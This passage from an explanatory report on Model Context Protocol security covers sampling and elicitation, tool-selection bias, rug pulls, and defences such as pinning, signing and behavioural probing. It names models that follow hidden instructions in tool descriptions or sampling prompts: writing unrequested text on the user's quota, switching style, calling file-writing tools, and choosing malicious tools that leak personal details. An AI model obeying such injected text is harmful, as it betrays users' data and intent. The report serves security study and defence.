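modelcontextprotocol.info calculated that a difference as large as GPT-5-Mini's would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.023). The combined improvement, from 60 to 85 percent, could easily be chance (p = 0.155). The test suggests that a few sentences from a server can greatly change how some models use its tools. It used only honest instructions, so it doesn't measure how models respond to malicious ones.

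Because models don't follow instructions reliably, the post advises server authors not to depend on instructions for critical actions, particularly in security or privacy. Fixed software rules are better for such actions. For example, a server that must back up a database before changing it should do so in its own code, since the model might skip the step. The post also recommends that hosts show users the instructions they add to the model's input and let users turn them off.

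### Requests from the server to the host

A server can make requests as well as answer them. It can use **sampling** to request generated text from the host's model and **elicitation** to request input from the user.

Before July 2026, a server could send these requests to the client as separate messages. They now travel inside the server's replies, in a pattern set out in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026). If a tool for deleting files needs confirmation, the exchange goes like this:

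1. The client calls the tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more input. The reply contains the question for the user and, optionally, a string that records how far the server has got.
3. The host asks the user.
4. The client repeats the original call, adding the user's answer and an exact copy of the string.
5. The server deletes the files and returns the result.

A server can reply in this way only when the client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt template, and it can make only the kinds of request that the client has declared it supports. Each question follows from an action that the user or the agent started, and Model Context Protocol presents this as a guarantee that nobody is "prompted out of nowhere". But the agent may have started the action without the user's knowledge. If a poisoned description makes the model call a tool, that tool's server can then ask the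 user a question. The server may repeat its request until it gets what it needs.

### Sampling

Sampling lets a server use a language model without paying for one. For example, a server that summarizes files can send a file's text to the host and ask the host's model to summarize it.

In a sampling request, the server writes the messages for the model and can suggest a system prompt, according to Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*. It can also include tool definitions that apply only to that request. These need not match the tools the server normally offers, so someone who inspected its `tools/list` reply could miss them.

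The host can change or ignore the system prompt that a server suggests for a sampling request, without telling the server. By default, the host doesn't add any of the user's conversation to the request, which limits what the server can learn from the answer. The specification says there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a sampling request, and that applications should let users view and edit the prompt. As with tool calls, this is strong advice rather than a requirement.

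Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling on a widely used coding assistant that it did not name. The researchers built a server with a tool for summarizing code, which worked as advertised but added hidden requests to its sampling prompts. They demonstrated three attacks:

- **Using the victim's quota.** The server asked for a fictional story as well as the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense, but the assistant condensed the output before displaying it and the user saw only the summary.
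- **Changing later answers.** The server had the model include an instruction in its summary, which then became part of the conversation. The assistant answered the user's next question in pirate speak.
- **Calling another tool.** The server's prompt made the model call a tool that wrote a file to the user's computer. The assistant mentioned this, but in the middle of the summary, where the user could easily overlook it.

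The quota attack depends most clearly on sampling, because without it a server can't normally run up charges by sending its own prompts to the user's model. The pirate attack depends less on sampling, since a malicious server could have put the same instruction directly in its tool's result. Unit 42 tested only one assistant and gives no success rates, and it notes that other assistants may display the model's output differently.

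The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, meaning the feature still works but new software should not adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the protocol could drop sampling as early as the first version released on or after July 28, 2027.

The main reasons for the decision were low adoption and complexity. Few clients support sampling, partly because a proper implementation needs approval screens and rules for choosing a model. The Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate sampling also described it as the most security-sensitive of the three features being retired together, because it creates opportunities for prompt injection and data theft.

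Moving sampling requests into replies doesn't make their contents safer. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* explains that these requests reach the same client code as before in the project's Python library. A host with a poor approval screen would have the same problem under the new revision.

Server developers who need a model are supposed to call a provider directly instead. The server's operator then pays for the text, so the server can't use up the user's quota by requesting it. But the host no longer controls which company's model processes the data, so a user who chose a host for its privacy terms might find that a server sends their files to another provider.

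### Elicitation

Elicitation sends the server's text to the user, so its main risk is that the server will deceive them. Elicitation can also make tools safer. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the database company Supabase said it would use elicitation to confirm actions such as a query that would delete data.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes two kinds of request. In form mode, the host displays a form based on the server's questions and returns the answers. In URL mode, the server gives the host the address of a web page where the user enters the information, and the host and the model never see what the user types.

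Servers must use URL mode for passwords, access keys and payment details. The client must show which server is requesting the information and let the user decline. It must also let the user edit a form before submitting it. Before opening a web page, it must show the full address and get the user's consent.

The rule against requesting passwords in forms applies to the server, so a malicious one can break it. The specification doesn't require clients to detect password fields, and the server writes the form's labels, so it could label a password field "workspace code". A host can reduce this risk by displaying a fixed warning, outside the server's control, that users should never enter passwords in these forms.

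URL mode creates a different risk, which the specification illustrates with two users of the same honest server, Alice and Bob. Alice starts a request that needs access to an outside service, and the server gives her a link to log in. She tricks Bob into opening it. Bob logs in, believing he is connecting his own account. If the server doesn't check who opened the link, it gives Alice access to Bob's account on the outside service.

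The specification describes this attack as a scenario rather than reporting an experiment. The specification requires the server to confirm that the person who completes the login is the one who started the request. Alice's host can't do this for the server, because Bob opens the link in his own browser.

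## Wording that biases which tool the model picks

A poisoned description usually contains instructions, but an author can also get a model to call their tool with ordinary sales language. Suppose a user has connected two weather servers, and one server's author describes its tool as the most accurate available. The model may choose that tool even though the description contains no instruction to do so. That author then receives the user's location and decides what forecast to return.

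An attacker may bias tool selection to make money rather than to obtain data. *MPMA* (2025) describes an attack in which a server's owner draws calls away from competing services and earns money from fees if the server is paid, or from advertising if it is free. Some MCP servers already put ads in their tool results. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured these ads and covered 173 ad networks. The ads are evidence of a commercial motive, but not of biased descriptions.

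### How the model chooses between similar tools

If the user asks about the weather in Paris and two tools could answer, the choice goes roughly like this:

1. The model reads the question and both tool definitions.
2. It compares them. A suitable tool has a description that mentions current weather and a schema that accepts a city.
3. If only one tool fits, the model normally picks it. If both fit, other wording or the order of the list can decide.

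In step 3, the model has little information besides the text of the definitions, unless the host adds more. A person choosing a weather app could read reviews or remember how accurate last week's forecasts were.

**Selection bias** is a model's systematic tendency to favour some tools for reasons unrelated to how useful they are for the task. It occurs without any attacker. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five interchangeable online services and wrote 100 questions for each group. They ran every question five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. An unbiased model would give each tool a fifth of the calls. The researchers measured the distance from that ideal as

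δ = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools and pᵢ is the share of calls that tool i received. The result is the share of calls that would have to move to make the split even. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one of five tools gets every call.

Across seven models, the average ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description matched the question in meaning. When no tool stood out, the models relied more on list position. Most of the larger models picked the same tools most often, so wording that raises a tool's share with one model may well do so with others.

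### How much a small edit can change

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, used 258 questions, each with one suitable tool. They added a copy of that tool with an edited description and tested each model with the two tools listed in both orders. For each model, the table shows the number of correct uses of the edited copy divided by the number for the original.

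| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool, with a request to call it whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim to be the most effective tool | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Google named as the developer | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claim of 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Several additions together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

A filter might catch the request in the first row because it is close to an instruction. But the bare claim in the second row more than tripled a tool's use, and GPT-4.1 responded almost as strongly to a claim that the tool was maintained.

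These edits mix praise with checkable statements. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) separated the two by using praise that contained no numbers or capabilities, such as "world-class". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable fact, such as a forecast's resolution, had only about as much effect as a single superlative.

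Praise misled the model most when it had to compare numbers. In one task the user needed 15 web sources, and the praised tool could return only 5. Across four such tasks, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose the inadequate tool from 16 to 51 percent. But neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the description praised it. Praise seems to influence difficult comparisons rather than override an obvious mismatch. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits after seeing the data, and both models are small. Exploratory tests on five models, including larger ones, also found a preference for sales language, which was weakest in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

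### Descriptions designed to win calls

An attacker can automate the search for attractive wording. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for malicious tools that requested personal details as arguments. They simulated agents in ten kinds of work, including portfolio management, and gave each an invented user profile. The system prompt marked the profile's 11 personal details as not to be disclosed. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool.

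| Model | Attacker knew the agent's field and tools | Attacker knew neither |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The paper's headline success rates of 81 to 95 percent apply only to the informed attacker. When the agents used MCP, that attacker still succeeded in 81 to 88 percent of runs. Agents that called the tool nearly always filled in the personal details. The three open models also completed the user's own task in at least 97 percent of the informed attacker's runs, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything. A system prompt telling the agent to refuse suspicious tools lowered the informed attacker's success rate by less than seven percentage points on every model.

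Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, ran a harder test, in which the malicious tool competed with a benign one that did the same job. They generated descriptions meant to look natural and get the model to choose the tool, and tested them on tools from real MCP servers. Llama 3.3 70B chose the malicious tool in 88.65 percent of tests with ten tools in the list and 80.14 percent with 20. The descriptions also worked on models that had not been used to develop them, including GPT-5, which chose the malicious tool in 92.13 percent of tests. The researchers tested only which tool the models chose and built no harmful tools.

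They compared their descriptions with four earlier kinds of description, including those from ToolHijacker, an attack introduced in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025). People ranked the descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). Five automated detectors also checked the malicious ones.

| Description | Success with ten tools | Average rank | Highest rate for any detector |
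|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, benign | – | 4.03 | – |
| With an instruction marked as important | 48.22% | 2.57 | 100% |
| ToolHijacker | 75.17% | 2.68 | 85.3% |
| Advertising style, from *MPMA* | 43.26% | 3.90 | 0.1% |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 73.05% | 3.81 | 2.12% |
| *Spoofing the Toolbox* | 88.65% | 4.00 | 4.25% |

Both people and detectors noticed the two kinds of description that contained obvious commands. The other three looked almost as innocent as the benign description, and hardly any detector flagged them. A filter that looks for commands would miss a claim that a tool gives reliable forecasts. A stricter filter would also flag honest descriptions, since Anthropic advises tool authors to explain when to use a tool. Scanners that look for other signs of malice would also miss descriptions that contain none.

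### Competing for a place in tool search

Tool search loads only the definitions that match a query. To be used, a tool must first appear in the search results, and the model must then choose it from them.

ToolHijacker aims a single tool definition at both stages. Its attacker can publish a tool on an open platform but can't see the other tools, the shortlist or its length. The attacker also can't send test queries to the target's search system or model. These limits are realistic for someone who uploads a server to a public directory.

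An attacker can also crowd legitimate tools off the shortlist that the model chooses from. In *ToolFlood* (2026), the attacker publishes many tools whose names and descriptions together match a wide range of requests. On ToolBench, a large collection of tools for research, malicious tools making up about 1 percent of the collection could dominate the shortlist up to 95 percent of the time. A more careful model would be little help, because it can't choose a legitimate tool that isn't on the shortlist.

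The attack targets searches that compare numerical representations of meaning, so the result may not carry over to keyword search. The attacker also needs somewhere to put all those tools, which is much easier in a directory that accepts anyone's server than among the five servers a user has installed. But one MCP server can offer many tools, so a host might reasonably limit how many places on a shortlist any server can take.

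### When persuasion becomes an attack

Honest authors also want the model to choose their tools. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) describes how poor descriptions cause the model to overlook the right tool or pick the wrong one. Rewriting a vague description to match the questions people ask helps prevent both failures. If the weather tool works as described and does nothing else, tuning a truthful description to win calls isn't malicious. Calling the tool "world-class" isn't malicious either, although the praise could lead the model to pass over another tool with a better forecast.

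Exaggeration is harder to judge. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied how it develops in a simulated market of real data tools, ten for Amazon and ten for Instagram. The researchers ran every tool beforehand, so they knew which questions each could answer. AI agents then acted as sellers and rewrote the tools' descriptions over 19 rounds. Each seller saw a sample of its own tool's output, and its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often.

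Sellers running on all five models tested claimed more and more for their tools. With four of the models, the buyers (also AI agents) did about as well as before, partly because longer lists of features helped them tell capable tools apart. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the sellers copied one another's claims until the descriptions looked alike, and buyers then mostly took the first tool in the list. Their success on Amazon questions fell from 89 to about 30 percent, close to the 28 percent they would have got by choosing at random.

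Tang and colleagues distinguish claims that the tool usually fails to deliver, which may be honest mistakes, from claims that contradict the evidence the seller had, which suggest dishonesty. Even then, it's unclear whom to blame when a company asks a model for more sales and the model invents features. In a shorter run on Amazon, one added sentence telling the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration mild.

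A false claim of official status is a clearer case. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected agents to an honest server with a tool for fetching datasets and to an attacker's server with a rival tool. The rival had an unrelated name but accepted suitable arguments. One version copied the honest tool's description exactly, and another added claims such as official verification or company approval. Each figure below comes from 50 trials.

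| Model | Chose the rival, copied description | Chose the rival, claim of approval | Asked the user, claim of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 42% | 56% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 50% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 is more vulnerable than its figure suggests, because its average rose to 25 percent when the researchers tried five different unrelated names. The claim had no effect on any model if the rival's arguments didn't suit the task. When the rival copied both the honest tool's name and its description, the claim added little, because GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 already chose the rival every time without it. Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user instead, which is safer than guessing but helps only if the user can tell which provider is genuine.

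A reasonable test for malice is whether the author knowingly uses the description to win calls that users would refuse if they knew what the tool did or who ran it. False content alone doesn't show malice, since an honest author may be wrong about their own tool. A true description can also be part of an attack. If a weather tool returns accurate forecasts but secretly sells each user's location, every sentence in its description may be correct, but the description deceives users by omitting the sale. Neither wanting to win calls nor causing harm is enough to show malice, because every author wants calls and a careless one can cause harm by accident. Knowingly making a false claim of official status is malicious under this test even if the tool works perfectly, because the claim misleads users about who receives their data.

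Platform reviewers can enforce simpler rules by reading a tool's definition, without working out what its developer intended. OpenAI's *app submission guidelines* prohibit descriptions and other text for the model that manipulate how it selects other plugins, or that "interfere with fair discovery". OpenAI also tells developers to avoid promotional or comparative tool names, such as those containing `best` or `official`. Such rules treat some harmless boasting as a violation.

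### Evidence beyond the author's own words

The host could remove sales language from a tool's description before the model reads it. *ToolTweak* (2025), which describes another attack on tool selection, tested paraphrasing the descriptions as a defence. A neutral paraphrase can remove the sales language, but it will preserve a false claim unless someone checks it.

*TRUSTDESC* (2026) instead generates a new description from the tool's code. In one test, models chose between an original tool and a copy with weakened security. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written both descriptions, the models chose the weakened copy 32.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice. The open model gpt-oss-120b wrote descriptions that were less useful here because they emphasized features over security. The method also needs the tool's code, which the host usually can't get for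 a remote server.

Putting a tool's limits in separate fields makes them easier to compare. In Wang's tests on tasks with numeric limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 88 percent of the time when separate fields replaced the prose and praise, up from 49 percent. Someone still has to verify the fields, because a tool's author could enter a false limit there as easily as in prose.

Records of past use would give the model evidence that the tool's author didn't write. Faghih and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could collect these records from many agents, and Tang and colleagues propose that marketplaces show which data each tool has actually returned. Call counts would be a poor substitute, because a tool that attracts calls through its description also builds up a high count. Even good records would be incomplete, since they can show that a weather tool's forecasts are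 accurate but not that its operator sells the locations it receives.

Independent ratings miss the same problems if they come from users who see only the forecasts, but they can still counter sales language. In Wang's exploratory tests, a star rating lowered the sales-heavy tool's share by 13 to 42 points across five models. A "Sponsored" label lowered it by 26 to 34 points in four of them, while a warning in the system prompt clearly affected only Claude. A new tool would have no ratings, though, and an attacker could try to fake some.

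Anbiaee and colleagues recommend tying each tool to a provider whose identity the host has verified. This would expose a provider that falsely claims to be the official weather service, but a provider using its real name could still exaggerate in the tool's description.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a model identify the suitable tools, then picking one of them at random. This greatly reduced selection bias in their tests. If one of five suitable weather tools were malicious, it would get about a fifth of the calls, however attractive its description. But the best tool would also get only a fifth, and an attacker could gain a larger share by publishing several copies of the malicious tool.

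## User approval and definitions that change after it

The user may still be able to refuse a server, its tools or a particular call, whatever a tool's description claims. These are three separate decisions, though a host may merge them or skip one.

| Approval | What the user agrees to | What the host may show | Advice on MCP's tools page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting a server | Running a program or contacting a remote service | The server's name and, for a local server, the command that starts it | None |
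| Accepting its tools | Letting the model read their definitions and request calls | Tool names, sometimes full descriptions | Make clear which tools the model can use |
| Allowing a call | Sending these arguments to this tool now | The tool's name and some or all of the arguments | Show the arguments and ask for confirmation |

The first approval matters most for a local server, which can usually access the same files as the user as soon as the host starts it, so the user needs to see the command that the host will run. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) records a flaw in Cursor versions up to 1.7.28 that let a specially made link bypass the usual warnings and hide that command from anyone who accepted the server.

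Even when the approval dialog is accurate, the user has little information for judging whether a server is safe. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, a public catalogue, for security weaknesses. The number of weaknesses found in a server had almost no correlation with its GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. Only 56 percent of a hand-checked sample of the findings were real, so scanner errors may have hidden a weak relationship.

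The second approval is the user's best chance to catch a poisoned description. Huang and colleagues found that Cline and Claude's command-line tool show descriptions on their configuration pages during setup but make important information harder to see once the tools are in use. Reading the descriptions of fifty tools is also a lot of work.

The third approval comes after the model has read the definitions, so the user can catch only what shows up in the arguments of a call.

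### How people handle repeated requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

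Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention approval fatigue. Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

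The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. On the other hand, the dangerous commands were obvious and visible, whereas a call that results from a poisoned description may look ordinary, or the host may hide the suspicious part. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

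People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections were probably about quality rather than safety. Still, a host might get more careful answers by asking fewer, more important questions.

Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used the automated check by default instead of asking the user about each action. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most Claude apps. As users approve fewer individual calls, more depends on the decisions they make when connecting a server, and the server can change afterwards.

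### The rug pull

In April 2025, Invariant Labs warned that a malicious server could replace a tool's description after the user had approved it, and called this a **rug pull**. The attack exploits a gap between the time of checking and the time of use, a familiar problem in computer security in which software checks something once and later relies on it without confirming that it hasn't changed.

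Suppose a host remembers approved tools only by server and name. A rug pull on the weather tool could then go like this:

1. **Monday, 9:00.** The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns `get_weather` with an honest description, which the user reads and accepts. The reply allows the client to reuse the list for ten minutes.
2. **Monday, 9:05.** The user asks about Paris. The client still has a fresh copy of the list, so the model reads the approved description.
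3. **Monday, 9:20.** The user asks about Rome. The copy has expired, so the client fetches the list again and gets the same text.
4. **Thursday, 14:00.** The server's operator adds an instruction to put the user's recent messages in the `location` argument.
5. **Thursday, 14:10.** The user asks for help with a letter. The client fetches the list, and the host finds `get_weather` among its approved tools. It gives the model the new description without asking the user.

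The user approved Monday's text, but on Thursday the model reads something else.

The operator of a remote server can change a tool's definition after approval at any time, without touching the user's computer. A local server can also do this without a package update if the program contains both versions from the beginning. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, for example, switched to its second description when it started for the second time. Christian Schneider, a security consultant, writes that a local server needs a package update first, which gives the user a chance to inspect the change, but that doesn't apply to such programs.

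Schneider cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients did not ask for approval again when a description changed. In March 2026, *MCP-38* also described clients as failing to alert users to changed definitions. Hosts change quickly, so some products may now behave differently.

### Change notices and caching

In MCP, a server should send a `notifications/tools/list_changed` message when its list of tools changes. A client that wants these notices opens a connection to listen for them. The message doesn't include the new definitions or describe what changed, but the client can then fetch the new list.

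The July 2026 revision also made two caching fields mandatory in every complete `tools/list` reply. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) defines them as follows:

- `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the client may treat its copy as fresh. A value of 600,000 means ten minutes, and 0 means the copy is out of date immediately.
- `cacheScope` determines who may reuse the copy. A shared gateway may give a `public` list to any user, whereas a `private` one is only for requests with the same authorization.

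These fields reduce traffic. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for `ttlMs`, a client that relies on notices alone can't tell a list that changes once a day from one that changes every second. The `ttlMs` value is a hint, so the server may change its tools before the time runs out, and clients can ignore it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the project's Python library sets the two fields to 0 and `private` unless the server's developer chooses otherwise.

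None of this protects the user from a malicious server, which can change a description without sending the notice. The client will still pick up the new text the next time it fetches the list. Sending the notice could even help the attacker, because it immediately makes the client's stored copy out of date, so the poisoned description may reach the model sooner. Nothing in the procedure requires the host to ask for the user's approval again.

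A long `ttlMs` only delays the next fetch, so the definition can still change. The delay can also prolong an attack. If a gateway stores a poisoned list marked `public`, it may keep giving that list to users after the operator has corrected the original.

MCP's maintainers have not settled how to handle tools that change after a user approves them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Charter*, adopted in June 2026, lists the meaning of change notices after approval as an open topic with no assigned lead. One question for the group is whether a changed tool should count as a new version, a reason to ask the user again or a security incident.

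### Two documented cases

*CVE-2025-54136* (2025), by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu of Check Point Research, describes a flaw of this kind in Cursor's initial approval of MCP servers. A software project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve each new entry but tied the approval to the entry's name. Someone who could edit a shared project could therefore add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and replace it with a malicious one. Cursor would then run the new command without asking whenever the colleague opened the project.

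Cursor ran the command itself, so this attack didn't need to mislead a model. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity. The attacker needed permission to edit the shared project or some way to change files on the victim's computer.

Check Point reported the problem on July 16, 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The researchers found that in this version any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt. But the configuration contains the command that starts a server, not the tool definitions that the server sends afterwards. Checking that file alone would not detect the change to `get_weather` in the timeline above.

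The second case involved a server that people were using. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through Postmark, was secretly copying every message to its developer's server. The developer had copied Postmark's own MCP code and published it under the same name on npm, a public library of software packages. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm.

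Koi found nothing malicious in the first 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the developer's address in the blind-copy field of every email, and according to Koi, nothing else changed. This rug pull was therefore in the code and did not involve the tool's description.

The call dialog would have shown nothing wrong either, because the server's code added the extra address after the call.

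ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload of postmark-mcp to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17. The package therefore accumulated 15 harmless versions in about two days, much less time than the months for which Koi wrote that a tool could be legitimate before turning malicious.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi's figure of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day rests on guesses about how many downloads were in active use and how much email each organization sent. Paubox, an email security company, reports 1,643 downloads in total. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that didn't remove the copies people had already installed.

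### Pinning a definition

Invariant Labs recommended **pinning**, in which the host stores a fingerprint of what the user approved and checks later versions against it. The fingerprint is usually a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a text. Changing even one character produces a different hash. For a tool definition, the procedure could be:

1. When the user approves a tool, the host takes its name, title, description, input and output schemas, and annotations. It puts them in a standard form, for example by sorting the fields, and calculates a hash.
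2. It stores the hash with the server's address and the full approved text.
3. Every time the client fetches the tool list, the host repeats the calculation before the model sees anything.
4. If the hashes match, the host passes the definition to the model. If they differ, it withholds the tool, shows the user the old and new text side by side, and asks again.
5. If the user accepts the change, the host stores the new hash. Otherwise the tool remains unavailable.

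The hash needs to cover the whole definition because, as Kosman showed, an argument's name can carry an attack too. The host should also treat any tool without a stored hash as unapproved. Otherwise, a server could leave its old tools unchanged and put malicious text in a new one. The server's `instructions` need their own hash because they arrive separately from the tool definitions.

Putting each description in a standard form before hashing it prevents false alarms. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) describes a checking program that wrongly reported 34 of 781 server descriptions as changed. Only the original program had trimmed blank space from the ends of each description before hashing it.

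A more serious problem is that honest developers often change their tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 percent of the original tools and removed another 22.1 percent. A hash can't distinguish a clearer explanation from a malicious instruction, so each of those modifications would trigger an approval prompt. Users who see mostly harmless changes may start approving them all, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did with commands.

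The prompts might come mainly from a few servers. Bharti followed the entries in the official registry for 89 days and found that the most active 5 percent of servers produced 61 percent of the changes, while three-quarters never changed. These entries contain a summary of at most 100 characters rather than the tool definitions, so changes to the definitions may not follow the same pattern. In a company, one reviewer could approve each change for everyone, which would spare most employees the prompts and give the reviewer reason to read closely.

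Pinning doesn't detect a description that was already poisoned when the user first approved it, because its hash will match every time. An attacker can also spread a later change over several updates so that each one looks minor when the user reviews it.

Hosts can pin the version of a local server's package as well as its tool definitions. This would have helped with postmark-mcp, because a user whose configuration specified version 1.0.15 would not have received 1.0.16 automatically. Checking only a hash of the tool definition would not have detected the update, because the hash would still have matched.

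### Signing a definition

A hash can show that a text has changed, but not who wrote it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposed adding digital signatures. A tool's provider signs the complete definition, including a version number and the permissions the tool needs, with a private key. The client verifies the signature with the matching public key and compares the definition with the one the user last approved.

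| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool the user hasn't approved before | Asks for approval |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| The same version with different contents | Logs possible tampering and asks again |
| An older version | Allows it, warns the user or blocks it, depending on the host's policy |

This would stop someone who broke into the weather company's web server but did not have its private key. It would also expose an impostor, provided the client knew which public key belonged to the real company. Bhatt and colleagues call impersonation "tool poisoning", so their claim to prevent tool poisoning doesn't cover hidden instructions. An attacker can sign a malicious description with their own key, and the signature will be valid.

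In one of the paper's examples, a user approves a tool that changes the desktop wallpaper, and its operator later rewrites the code so that it also uploads financial documents, without changing the version number. Bhatt and colleagues suggest including a hash of the technical contract for the tool's underlying service, so that a change to the contract would require a new version and a new approval. But the operator could add the uploads without changing the contract, and the signature and hash would still match.

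Signing also works only if providers keep their keys safe, clients agree on whose keys to trust, and enough of both adopt the system. ETDI is not part of MCP. A separate proposal for checking a server's credentials before a host uses it was still a draft in June 2026, when the Security Interest Group listed it for discussion.

### What the official registry can verify

A registry could give hosts an independent copy of each tool definition to compare with the server's reply, but the official MCP registry doesn't store these definitions. Kraishan collected all 72,606 version records for the registry's 21,643 servers in August 2026 and found that the format has no field for tool definitions. The records contain a short description of the server, its installable packages and the addresses of remote services. Even if the registry has confirmed who published an entry, it can't confirm that the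 current definition of `get_weather` matches the one a reviewer read.

The details the registry does store change often. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1 percent had changed their description, packages or addresses, and 370 had moved a remote service to a different host under the same registry name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can tell a company that has changed its hosting provider from an attacker who has taken over its entry.

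Kraishan recommends that the registry store each version of the tool definitions, let clients retrieve the differences between versions, and treat a new host as a reason to ask the user for approval again. These measures would make changes visible, although someone would still have to judge whether a change was harmful.

The same scan looked for obvious hidden instructions in tool definitions and found none. That is mildly reassuring about published code, but the scanner could recover definitions from only 4,238 repositories, and it would have missed disguised instructions. The operator of a remote server can also run code that differs from what they publish.

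### When only the behaviour changes

Neither pinning nor signing covers a remote server's code, so *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool's behaviour instead. When a host first accepts a tool, it sends the tool a set of test inputs and records the answers. Before using the tool later, the host repeats a secret random selection of those tests and compares the results, ignoring details that normally vary, such as timestamps. If the answers differ too much, the host doesn't use the tool.

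The researchers retested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks to see how often their behaviour changed. Seven tools began to give different responses even though the researchers had pinned the server versions. These changes weren't necessarily malicious, but they show that pinning a server's version doesn't guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way.

In an experiment with deliberately altered tools, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by bad data from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two altered tools passed every time because none of the recorded tests triggered the change.

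Testing a tool's responses also can't reveal theft that leaves those responses unchanged. For example, the blind copy that postmark-mcp added to emails would be hard to detect if the tool still reported only that it had sent the email, and testing it would have meant sending real messages.

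## How often models follow poisoned tool definitions

The calculator and WhatsApp demonstrations show that a model can follow instructions hidden in a tool definition, but they don't measure how often this happens. Researchers have been measuring that since 2025, and have found attack success rates for individual models from under 1 percent to more than 70 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences between the models, but much also comes from differences between the tests.

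### What a test has to specify

An attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of valid test runs. It means little unless the researchers also specify:

- **The attacker.** Someone who publishes one malicious server and waits has much less power than someone who can practise on the target model and try again.
- **The task.** A request for a forecast gives the model no reason to open files, whereas a request to tidy a project folder does.
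- **The model**, including its settings and the software that runs its tool calls.
- **The definition of success.**

Suppose a poisoned weather tool contains an instruction to send a private file to an outside address. A test could count the attack as successful at any of three points.

| Success means | What it shows | What could still go wrong for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a request to send the file | The model followed the instruction | The host blocks the request |
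| The host runs the request | Nothing outside the model stopped it | The call fails, or sends the wrong data |
| The attacker's computer receives the file | The theft worked | Nothing |

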